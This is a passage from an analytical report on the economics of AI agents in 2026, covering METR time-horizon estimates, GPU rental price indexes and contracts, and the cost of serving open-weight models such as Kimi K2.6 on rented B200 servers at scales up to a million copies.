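Both analyses depend on a small number of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original data had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. METR (2026) expanded the set in January, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, estimates that a time horizon is usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models.

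METR's human times also leave out failed attempts. This favours humans in a comparison with cost-of-pass, which includes the cost of the AI's failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more certain than any individual horizon.

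Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. This could matter for the reply, which follows models as their horizons grow from minutes to hours. If token use depends on difficulty, the cost ratio should have fallen as horizons grew from two minutes to 30, and a flat ratio could conceal some increase in spending. However, Bai and colleagues found only a weak link between token use and the time experts expected a task to take.

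Prices based on METR's tasks may also understate the cost of ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success, extrapolated from METR's data, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of ability, so the comparison is indirect. But even if the true gap is only a tenth as large, many tasks that look affordable on the benchmark would be several horizon lengths long in practice, and most of the money would be spent on failed attempts.

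### METR's comparison of human and AI budgets

Ord's figures and those in the reply include only the cost of running the model. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, July 2026) also includes the cost of human labour and of computing power for experiments. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

METR tried this out on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR's agents could spend up to $10,000 per run and had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

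GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the training time by about 1 percent, which would have cost about $2,500 with human labour. Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5 percent, which would have cost about $3,750. If these two agents used their whole budgets, GPT-5.5 was about four times as expensive as people and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.7 times.

This result is compatible with a cost ratio of 3 percent on other tasks. The agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. In METR's earlier tests, agents tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The models in the study are also older than those in the previous section. Even so, the result is a reason not to multiply a low hourly rate by a large number of hours and assume that the work will get done.

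The four measures suit different purposes:

| Measure | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's hourly cost | Spending limit per task ÷ horizon reached | Finding how much a larger budget helps the same model |
| Cost ratio | Cost of a successful run ÷ human cost | Checking whether successes are getting more expensive relative to people |
| Cost-of-pass | Cost per attempt ÷ chance of success | Estimating the price of a finished task |
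| Expenditure horizon | Largest budget with which an agent matches a person | Deciding when to pay people instead |

The reply has stronger evidence about the trend. It uses more models and the cost of actual runs, and its result holds under several spending caps. Ord's upward trend depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices are doubtful. METR's July note also cites McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who found that newer models improve mainly by doing more tasks, more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. However, Ord's curves do show that pushing any one model to its limit is expensive.

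### What an agent-hour buys

The reference agent costs $15.20 an hour to run with Fable 5.2. To do an hour of human work for $3.60, which is 3 percent of a $120 hourly wage, it would have to finish about 4.2 hours of human work in each hour that it runs. This is plausible for successful runs on METR's kind of task, because agents work much faster than people. If half the attempts failed and cost the same as the successes, the agent would finish only 2.1 hours of human work per hour, and each hour of finished work would cost $7.20.

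Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, from 11 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes of human work per agent-hour, implies a price of about $8 to $83 for an hour of finished work. Both calculations apply data from older models to Fable 5.2. The lower prices are for well-specified software tasks that the model can usually complete. Messier or longer work could cost more than $83, and the agent may never complete some tasks, however long it runs.

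## What a rented GPU costs in December 2026

Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware pays by the GPU-hour instead of by the token. In early December 2026, a B200, Nvidia's data-center chip from 2024, costs between $6.62 and $8.92 an hour, depending on the price index. The older H100 costs $3.08 an hour, according to Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rental prices. A customer who wants a few GPUs can expect to pay roughly these rates, but one who orders thousands may have to wait months and pay a large sum in advance.

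### Who rents out GPUs

Hyperscalers are big cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), that rent out computing of every kind. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, specialise in GPUs. Marketplaces let many owners rent out their machines.

Some companies that bought GPUs for their own AI work now rent them out too. SpaceX leases Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Some renters also divide up their clusters and sublet the parts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

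### Kinds of contract

An on-demand renter pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Providers usually set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, GPUs tend to run out before the price goes up.

Interruptible rentals, also called spot or preemptible, are usually cheaper because the provider can take the GPU back for another customer. An agent running on that GPU would then lose its cache.

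Fixed-term contracts run from one month to five years. SemiAnalysis's published prices for terms of three months or more assume the customer pays 25 percent in advance. Most of the money in the rental market is in contracts of at least six months, and most large neoclouds prefer terms of a year or longer. The biggest deals last four or five years and are mainly with AI developers, who rent 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity at a time, or about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

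Buyers and sellers negotiate these long contracts privately, so most public prices are for short rentals, often of GPUs that a provider has left over.

### Four prices for the same chip

GPU rental has no equivalent of the standard oil price. CF Benchmarks (2026), a company that calculates financial indexes, noted in July that no single reference price for renting H100s was widely established, and launched an index of its own. At least four others cover the B200:

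| Index | Price per B200-hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $8.92 | Completed rentals at spot prices |
| Platts | $8.24 | Daily assessments of the US market for on-demand and interruptible rentals |
| Silicon Data | $7.21 | On-demand rentals from neoclouds |
| SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | A weighted average of prices at many providers, in which hyperscalers count most |

Ornn's index uses only completed transactions. Intercontinental Exchange, which runs the New York Stock Exchange, plans to base futures contracts on it (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

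Platts, the commodity-price service of S&P Global, is the newest of the four. It launched 16 daily prices on December 1 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover four Nvidia chips, each with an on-demand and an interruptible price, and Platts quotes each price both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains how the lowest of the four prices is calculated. The company collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, and reduces them to one price per provider per hour. The index rejects implausibly large price jumps and, when a price is missing, uses the provider's last one for a limited time. SemiAnalysis also adds a survey of contract prices for the H100, but has no such survey for the B200.

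The $2.30 gap between the highest and lowest index comes partly from this choice of providers and contracts, and partly from the difference between what sellers ask and what renters pay. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

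For the B200, however, the index of completed rentals is the highest of the four. Scarcity is a likely reason. When cheap providers have nothing left, new customers have to rent from expensive ones, but the cheap providers' list prices may still count in an average. SemiAnalysis' index could also be slower to follow a rising market because it is protected against sudden jumps.

The true spread may be even wider. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on November 28, without naming the index it used.

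The calculations in later sections use Silicon Data's price of $7.21 per B200-hour, which is within the range of the other indexes and is for on-demand rental, with no long commitment. At that price, a server with eight B200s costs $57.68 an hour, or about $505,000 a year. Using Ornn's price instead would raise every GPU cost by 24 percent, bringing the server to about $625,000 a year, while SemiAnalysis' price would lower every GPU cost by 8 percent, bringing it to about $464,000.

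### How the forecasts failed

GPU rental prices fell steadily for most of 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100 dropped from $5.78 in early 2024 to $2.79 in July 2025. Most of the industry expected prices to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, could do the same work at a much lower cost. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of Silicon Data recalls people asking why anyone needed a price index if prices would fall forever.

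The price of a one-year H100 contract reached its low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. It passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 by March, almost 40 percent above the low. By then, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to rising demand and constrained supply. Open-weight models and coding agents became much more popular, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter. Memory chips became several times as expensive as they had been a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new data centers.

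The composite index for the H100 barely changed, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, even though the one-year price had risen by more than a third and SemiAnalysis' own table listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. A stable index price therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can rent at that price.

The B200's price rose much faster. The investor Tunguz noted in April that Ornn's price had gone from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. It climbed to $6.11 on May 30 and then fell back, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would reach a new high, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). Ornn's current price is $8.92, 46 percent above the May high.

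Silicon Data's forward curve, which lists a price for each of the coming months, was also far too low. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the curve as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices. Its B200 price for November 2026 was $3.91 an hour, but the company's index is now $7.21, 84 percent higher. A buyer who used the curve to budget for a year of 1,000 B200s would have set aside $34 million and would now need $63 million.

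Cloud providers then raised their list prices. AWS raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia GPUs by 20 percent in the summer, according to the business site ARPU. Nebius raised on-demand prices for four GPU models by 17 to 21 percent on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

The market began to cool in November. According to Parekh, Ornn's prices were down from their recent peaks by 24 percent for the B300, 16 percent for the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and about 9 percent for the B200. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. New US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips could free more GPUs for other renters. In June, the bank JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million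 in 2027.

But the evidence for a lasting fall is mixed. In the last week of November, the index that EconoTimes cited rose 4.7 percent for the B200 and 14.7 percent for the H200. The B200's price roughly tripled over the past year on Ornn's index, so a yearly budget based on any single day's price could easily be wrong by tens of percent.

### What a large buyer pays

A price index doesn't show how many GPUs are available at that price. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s. Half of the providers it asked had sold out completely, and most expected no GPUs of that generation to become available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

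Customers who needed a B200 immediately could pay far more than the index price. SemiAnalysis reported customers competing for interruptible B200s at AWS for $14 an hour, nearly four times its own April composite price of $3.68 for the chip.

Some larger customers pay less per GPU, however. SpaceX had been asking $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while its biggest customers, such as Anthropic and Google, paid about $10 to $12. In November, it lowered the price for small clusters to $10 to $12. Both price ranges are higher than the B200 indexes, perhaps because they include more expensive Blackwell models. Anthropic's and Google's contracts were worth billions of dollars a month, which an unknown buyer could not offer.

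A buyer who commits for longer can get a lower hourly price. The B200 costs $6.72 an hour on a 12-month contract and $5.99 on a 24-month contract, which is 7 and 17 percent less than Silicon Data's on-demand price of $7.21. If the on-demand price stayed the same, the 12-month contract would save money only for a buyer who needed the GPU for more than about 11 months, and the 24-month contract only for one who needed it for more than about 20.

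The 24-month price is equivalent to one year at $6.72 and a second at $5.26. This suggests that the market again expects prices to fall, although its past predictions have been poor. Long contracts are not always cheaper. SiliconANGLE reported in April that some companies paid more than the on-demand price to reserve GPUs because they were worried about future supply.

Term contracts also require much more money upfront. A thousand B200s cost about $59 million at the 12-month price, so a 25 percent prepayment would be nearly $15 million. Renting the same GPUs on demand would cost about $173,000 for the first day, if a provider had that many available.

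Some providers require longer contracts. The news summary *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that CoreWeave extended its minimum contract from one year to three and raised its prices by 20 percent. Even at the 24-month price, renting a thousand B200s for three years would cost about $157 million.

If no provider has enough GPUs, a buyer could try to have a new cluster built, but this requires a good credit rating. Cloud companies borrow heavily to build clusters, and SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that most banks rely on a tenant with an investment-grade rating or a guarantee from a company that has one. A new company with plenty of cash but no credit history might itself have to pay for much of the construction.

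Very large blocks of GPUs sometimes become available. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the market price of $6.53 that Parekh gives. Renting them all would cost about $250,000 an hour, or $2.2 billion for a year.

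## A trillion-parameter model on eight rented GPUs

A server with eight B200 GPUs can hold an open-weight model with a trillion parameters and about 80 copies of the reference agent. Renting the server costs $57.68 an hour, or $0.72 per copy. An hour with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $15.20, about 20 times as much. The cost per copy is only this low if the server is always full and there is no shortfall in speed. With realistic losses, the same amount of text costs about $1 to $3.

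### The model and the server

This calculation uses Kimi K2.6, a smaller predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is no longer one of the strongest models, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts its ability close to GPT-5's. However, its architecture is public, and there are good measurements of its speed on B200s.

The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists a trillion parameters, of which the model uses only 32 billion for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, all but one of the model's 61 layers each contain 384 small networks, the experts. Each of these layers uses eight experts selected for the token, plus one more that handles every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, takes about a tenth as much computation per token as training Llama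 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Using only some of the experts for each token does not save memory, because the next token may need any of them and the server has to keep them all in memory. Moonshot AI stores the experts' weights in four bits each and the other weights in 16 bits. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, gives the model's full size as 610 GB. A version in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, takes about 590 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*. The calculation uses 600 GB.

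NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB of memory for its eight-GPU B200 server, which can deliver 64 terabytes a second to the chips. That total matches the 180 GB per GPU in NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*.

### How many copies fit in memory

The number of copies depends on how much memory the weights leave for the caches:

copies = (memory − weights) ÷ (cache per token × context length)

The size of the cache per token depends on the model's attention mechanism, the part that looks up relevant earlier text. In most models, each attention head or group of heads in a layer stores its own numbers for every token. Kimi K2.6 compresses the numbers for all heads in a layer into one short list, using a method DeepSeek introduced called multi-head latent attention. Zhao and colleagues give 70.272 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers, like K2.6. That is 576 two-byte numbers per layer. Raschka's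 *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same amount for Kimi K2.7 Code, which has the same text architecture as K2.6.

At 150,000 tokens, one copy's cache takes up 10.5 GB, so the number of copies is:

(1,440 GB − 600 GB) ÷ 10.5 GB = 80

With caches as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, the same 840 GB would hold only about 11 copies.

The context length is well supported. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, in which the median call had 142,016 input tokens. The median output was 444 tokens, compared with 1,800 for the reference agent.

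The other inputs could raise or lower the number of copies. Each call also brings in 5,000 new tokens, and making room for them lowers the number to 77. The software that runs the model needs memory too, and every 5 percent of the total that it reserves leaves room for seven fewer copies. But the NVFP4 version of the model stores its cache in eight bits per number instead of 16, which would make room for about 160 copies.

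### How fast the copies write

To write one token for every copy, the GPUs have to read the weights once and each copy's cache once. With 80 copies, the memory is full, so a step means reading nearly all of it:

1,440 GB ÷ 64,000 GB per second = 22.5 milliseconds

Each copy gets one token per step, or at most 44 tokens a second. Even this maximum is slightly below the reference agent's 50 tokens a second.

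A mixture of experts saves little time here, because 80 copies use many different experts at the same time. If the model picked eight of the 384 experts at random for each token, 80 tokens would use about 81 percent of the experts in a layer. The step would take about 21 milliseconds instead of 22.5, and each copy could write 48 tokens a second.

Most of the reading is for the caches, which take up 840 GB, compared with 600 GB for the weights.

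### Why the first copy is so expensive

The server costs $57.68 an hour however many copies it runs:

| Copies on the server | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $57.68 |
| 10 | $5.77 |
| 40 | $1.44 |
| 80 | $0.72 |

The first copy therefore costs $57.68 an hour and the next 79 cost nothing extra. The 81st would need a second server.

A copy with the server to itself writes faster, because the GPUs only have to read one cache and the experts that copy uses. It might reach 140 tokens a second, by a rough estimate using Epoch AI's figures for real efficiency. With 80 copies sharing the server and no other speed-up, the same figures give 12.5 tokens a second for each copy. The lone copy would write 11 times as fast as each of the 80 but cost 80 times as much per hour.

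The model could also run on four B200s, which have 720 GB of memory, enough for the weights and 11 copies. If a provider rented out half a server, this would cost $28.84 an hour, or $2.62 per copy. The other four GPUs would add 69 copies for another $28.84 an hour, or $0.42 each, because the weights are already in memory.

Stronger compression lowers the minimum cost further, though it can make a model less accurate. Unsloth offers a 340 GB version of Kimi K2.6 that generates more than 40 tokens a second on a machine with 350 GB of memory. Two B200s could hold this version and one copy's cache for $14.42 an hour. Someone who wants only one copy could also buy a machine. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the full DeepSeek-V3 at almost 20 tokens a second on a server with a consumer GPU. The server costs about $10,000, roughly the same as renting eight B200s for a week.

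An API has no such minimum. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, also has a trillion parameters and costs $0.70 per million input tokens, $0.07 for cached tokens and $2.10 for output. Running the reference agent on it would cost $1.78 an hour. Someone who needed fewer than about 33 copies would pay less for Mistral's API than for a server of eight B200s.

### What real servers lose

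Memory chips rarely deliver their rated speed, and GPUs also have to exchange data at every step. Epoch AI estimated these losses by fitting a model of the hardware to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 30 percent of their rated memory speed and 65 percent of their rated computing speed, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. With these losses, a step for the full server takes 80 milliseconds instead of 22.5.

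Operators can recover much of this with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Chips with spare computing power can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple the writing speed for a given number of copies.

If the copies write more slowly than the reference agent, they need more than an hour to produce its 180,000 tokens:

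| Assumption | Tokens per second per copy | Cost of 180,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rated memory speed | 44 | $0.81 |
| Epoch AI's losses, with speculative decoding | 37.5 | $0.96 |
| Half the rated speed | 22 | $1.62 |
| Epoch AI's losses, without speculative decoding | 12.5 | $2.88 |

A renter who required 50 tokens a second from each copy could run fewer copies. With speculative decoding and Epoch AI's figures for efficiency losses, the server could run about 43 at that speed, for $1.34 an hour each.

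The server also has to read new input, which for eighty reference agents comes to 40 million tokens an hour. At a context of 150,000 tokens, each new token requires about 64 billion operations with the weights and 300 billion to compare it with the earlier text. Eight B200s are rated at about 36 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second. At 65 percent of that speed, the reading would take about ten minutes of every hour.

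Those ten minutes of reading don't have to reduce how much the server writes. Reading mainly uses the processors and writing mainly uses the memory, so a server can do both at once if it breaks the input into small pieces, a technique called chunked prefill. If the server did them separately, each copy-hour would cost about a fifth more.

Without caching, an hour's 8,000 calls would take more than three hours of computing.

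Unlike the other losses, waiting can make an agent-hour cheaper. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, developers' agents spent about 60 percent of their active time waiting for tools. During a wait, the server can move an agent's cache to its ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper than GPU memory, and give the space to another agent. If this worked perfectly, 80 places could serve 200 such agents at $0.29 an hour each. But each agent would write less, so the cost per token would be the same.

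Empty places do raise the cost per token. A renter whose server is half full on average pays $1.44 per copy-hour.

### How the estimate compares with measurements

The closest measurements come from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*. Each test request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The throughput figures include both, so only one ninth of the tokens are output. Dividing that ninth by the speed each user receives gives the number of users the hardware can serve at once:

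| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per GPU | Users on eight GPUs | Cost per user-hour at $7.21 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,732 | 140 | $0.41 |
| 50 | 3,449 | 61 | $0.94 |
| 75 | 2,265 | 27 | $2.15 |
| 100 | 1,510 | 13 | $4.30 |
| 150 | 485 | 3 | $20.07 |

The dollar figures are much higher than SemiAnalysis' own, which assume that a B200 costs only $1.73 to $2.60 an hour.

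At the reference agent's speed, eight GPUs served 61 users, and the cost was $0.94 an hour. The speed formula gives an ideal speed of 100 tokens a second for 61 copies with such short contexts, but they wrote 50, half the ideal. Epoch AI's losses would give 26 tokens a second without speculative decoding and 79 with it, so the measured speed falls between the two. A server that also reached half its ideal speed with 80 long contexts would produce the reference agent's text for $1.62.

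The number format affects cost almost as much as the hardware does. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* compares Moonshot's original four-bit format with Nvidia's on the same chip. At 40 tokens a second per user, the original format cost $0.397 per million tokens and Nvidia's cost $0.154. A renter who downloaded the original weights could therefore pay about 2.6 times as much as one who chose the version in Nvidia's format.

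*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a more realistic test of memory, which replayed recorded Claude Code sessions on a range of servers. Eight B200s running DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 22 million tokens of cache in GPU memory, enough for 147 reference agents. By the same measure, Kimi K2.6 has room for 12 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more parameters (1.6 trillion), but its cache takes much less memory per token.

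The server handled 196 sessions at a time in this test. It found 73 percent of the input in GPU memory and nearly 20 percent in ordinary memory, so moving caches between the two works in practice. On eight B300s, which have 50 percent more memory, the space for caches nearly doubled to 43 million tokens. The formula predicts this kind of jump because all the extra memory is available for caches.

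Figures DeepSeek published in early 2025 offer a check on older hardware. They cover one day of serving its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At an assumed $2 an hour each, the GPUs cost $87,072, or $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

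Each eight-GPU server used for generating text produced about 14,800 tokens a second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a server handled about 700 users at once, nearly nine times as many as the 80 copies on the newer B200s. The main reason is that contexts were short, averaging 4,989 tokens according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. The reference agent's context is 30 times as long, so a server would have room for about 23 users if the number of users fell in proportion.

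At the current H100 price of $3.08, those 23 copies would cost about $1.05 an hour each. Each copy would need 2.4 hours to write the reference agent's 180,000 tokens, which would cost about $2.50. This conversion is crude and leaves out the separate servers that DeepSeek used for reading input, but the result is within the range of $1 to $3 for Kimi K2.6.

### Shorter contexts and larger clusters

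Halving the context doubles the number of copies that fit in memory:

| Context length in tokens | Copies that fit | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 598 | $0.10 |
| 50,000 | 239 | $0.24 |
| 150,000 | 80 | $0.72 |
| 262,144 (the model's limit) | 46 | $1.25 |

The savings at short contexts are largely theoretical, because speed limits the number of copies before memory does. In SemiAnalysis' tests, requests used at most 9,000 tokens of context, and the memory had room for about 1,400 requests, but the hardware could serve only 140 users at 30 tokens a second each. Adding copies beyond that point only makes all of them slower.

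*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) examines this trade-off between speed and cost per token for several popular models. Its calculation includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data, which matters more as an operator spreads a model over more GPUs.

A larger cluster lowers the cost per agent because more agents can share a single set of weights. Seventy-two B200s have 12,960 GB of memory. With one copy of the weights, they could hold about 1,170 reference agents at $0.44 an hour each, 39 percent less than on separate servers. Sharing the weights more widely would save little more, since each agent's cache alone takes up $0.42 worth of GPU memory per hour.

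The GPUs need very fast connections because, at every layer, each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an ordinary data-center network would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user even in the best case. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which connect 72 GPUs directly, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

Measurements show large gains from such racks, although the racks also contain newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.082 on a GB200 rack and $0.59 on H100s when each user receives 54 tokens a second. These are costs for a very large owner, so a renter would pay more for either.

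*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an even larger difference in a test by the company Artificial Analysis. A rack of 72 GB300s supported 57.5 coding agents per GPU, while an H200 supported 1.4. The agents' contexts averaged about 27,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. If cache size were the only limit, contexts of 150,000 tokens would reduce the 57.5 agents to about 10 per GPU. The estimate of 80 copies on eight B200s is also 10 per GPU, but the chips and speed requirements are different.

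Older chips are not a bargain for this purpose. At Parekh's figure of $6.53 an hour for an H200, each agent in that test would cost about $4.70 an hour, even with a short context.

### Why the API price is twenty times as high

An hour of the reference agent costs $15.20 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.72 with Kimi K2.6 on rented GPUs, a ratio of 21. But these are different models, and Fable 5.2 is much more capable. Comparing API and rental costs for the same open-weight model gives a smaller gap:

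| Model | API price per agent-hour | Rented GPUs, before losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | $1.78 | $0.85 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.23 | $0.39 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $5.80 | $0.49 | 12 |

The rental figures for Mistral and Kimi come from applying the memory formula to the cache sizes Raschka lists, on the assumption that both models' weights take up as much space per parameter as Kimi K2.6's. The DeepSeek figure uses the 22 million tokens that Quilici and colleagues measured.

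Renting would save nothing with Mistral Large 4 if losses doubled the cost, which they easily could. So for the cheaper open models, most of the apparent savings from renting disappear once the server runs at a realistic speed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs two servers of eight B200s, so running even one copy costs $115 an hour. But its cache uses less than half as much memory per token as K2.6's, and the two servers would have room for about 237 copies. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains that 24 of its layers select at most 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to at each step, which also reduces the computation needed for long contexts. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily cost more per copy, as long as its servers are full.

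In practice, the cost also depends on the software. Quilici and colleagues found that B200s initially ran Kimi K3 very badly because a leading open-source program could not combine speculative decoding with the method that B200s used to split the model between servers. A renter could have paid several times the theoretical cost for that reason alone.

The seller's profit accounts for part of the remaining gap. DeepSeek calculated that its day of traffic would have earned $562,027 at R1's prices for every token, almost 6.5 times the cost of the GPUs. Its actual revenue was lower, since the traffic included its website and app as well as the API. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its API revenue after serving costs, which would explain a factor of two in the gap. Moonshot sold Kimi K2.6 at close to cost.

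Faster output and spare capacity also raise the price. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, a token cost almost ten times as much at 150 tokens a second as at 30. A developer needs enough GPUs for its busiest hours, and API customers pay for the spare capacity through the token price.

A developer with its own GPUs can charge less than a renter's costs and still make a profit. SemiAnalysis assumes a price of $1.73 for a large cloud company, less than a quarter of the $7.21 that a renter pays for a B200. At the lower price, a copy of Kimi K2.6 would cost $0.17 an hour before losses.

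Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic does not publish its architectures, but if Fable 5.2 had the same size and cache as Kimi K3.1 Pro, each copy would also need about $0.49 of rented GPU time an hour before losses. Most of the $15.20 would then pay for non-hardware items such as research, training and profit. Someone who stole the weights would avoid those costs and could run a frontier model for roughly the price of an open one.

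## The yearly bill for a thousand to a million copies

A thousand reference agents running all year cost about $133 million through Anthropic's API, or about $6.3 million on rented GPUs before losses. At constant prices, a million of them cost a thousand times as much:

| Copies | Claude Fable 5.2 through the API | B200s, ideal | Rent, ideal | B200s, half speed | Rent, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
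| 1,000 | $133 million | 100 | $6.3 million | 225 | $14 million |
| 10,000 | $1.33 billion | 1,000 | $63 million | 2,250 | $142 million |
| 100,000 | $13.3 billion | 10,000 | $632 million | 22,500 | $1.42 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $133 billion | 100,000 | $6.3 billion | 225,000 | $14.2 billion |

The API column uses $15.20 per agent-hour. The ideal rental columns assume that each B200 rents for $7.21 an hour and runs ten copies of Kimi K2.6, which works out to $0.72 per agent-hour. The half-speed columns assume that the GPUs' memory delivers half its rated speed and each copy writes 22 tokens a second instead of 50, so the renter needs 2.25 times as many GPUs to produce the same amount of text.

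Fable 5.2 is a much stronger model than Kimi K2.6, so the two bills do not pay for the same work.

### How much the assumptions matter

For a million copies on rented GPUs, the bill ranges from $2.5 billion to $505 billion a year:

| Assumption | B200s | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wait for tools 60 percent of the time, and others use the gaps | 40,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Ideal case | 100,000 | $6.3 billion |
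| Estimated hardware losses, with speculative decoding | 133,000 | $8.4 billion |
| Ideal case at $10 to $12 per GPU-hour | 100,000 | $8.8 to $10.5 billion |
| Half the rated memory speed | 225,000 | $14.2 billion |
| Estimated hardware losses, without speculative decoding | 400,000 | $25 billion |
| A separate eight-GPU server for every copy | 8 million | $505 billion |

The agents in the first row also write less. SpaceX's largest customers paid the $10 to $12 price for Blackwell chips before November.

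Sharing servers affects the yearly bill far more than anything else in the table. A million copies run by one operator can share 12,500 servers, but a million independent copies, each on its own server, would need 80 times as many.

The choice of model affects the API bill most. A million reference agents would cost $265 billion a year with GPT-6 Astra, $11 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2 billion with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The last figure is below the ideal GPU rent for Kimi K2.6, so a buyer content with a small model might do better to use an API than to rent GPUs.

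These figures will date quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

### Comparison with the world's computing power

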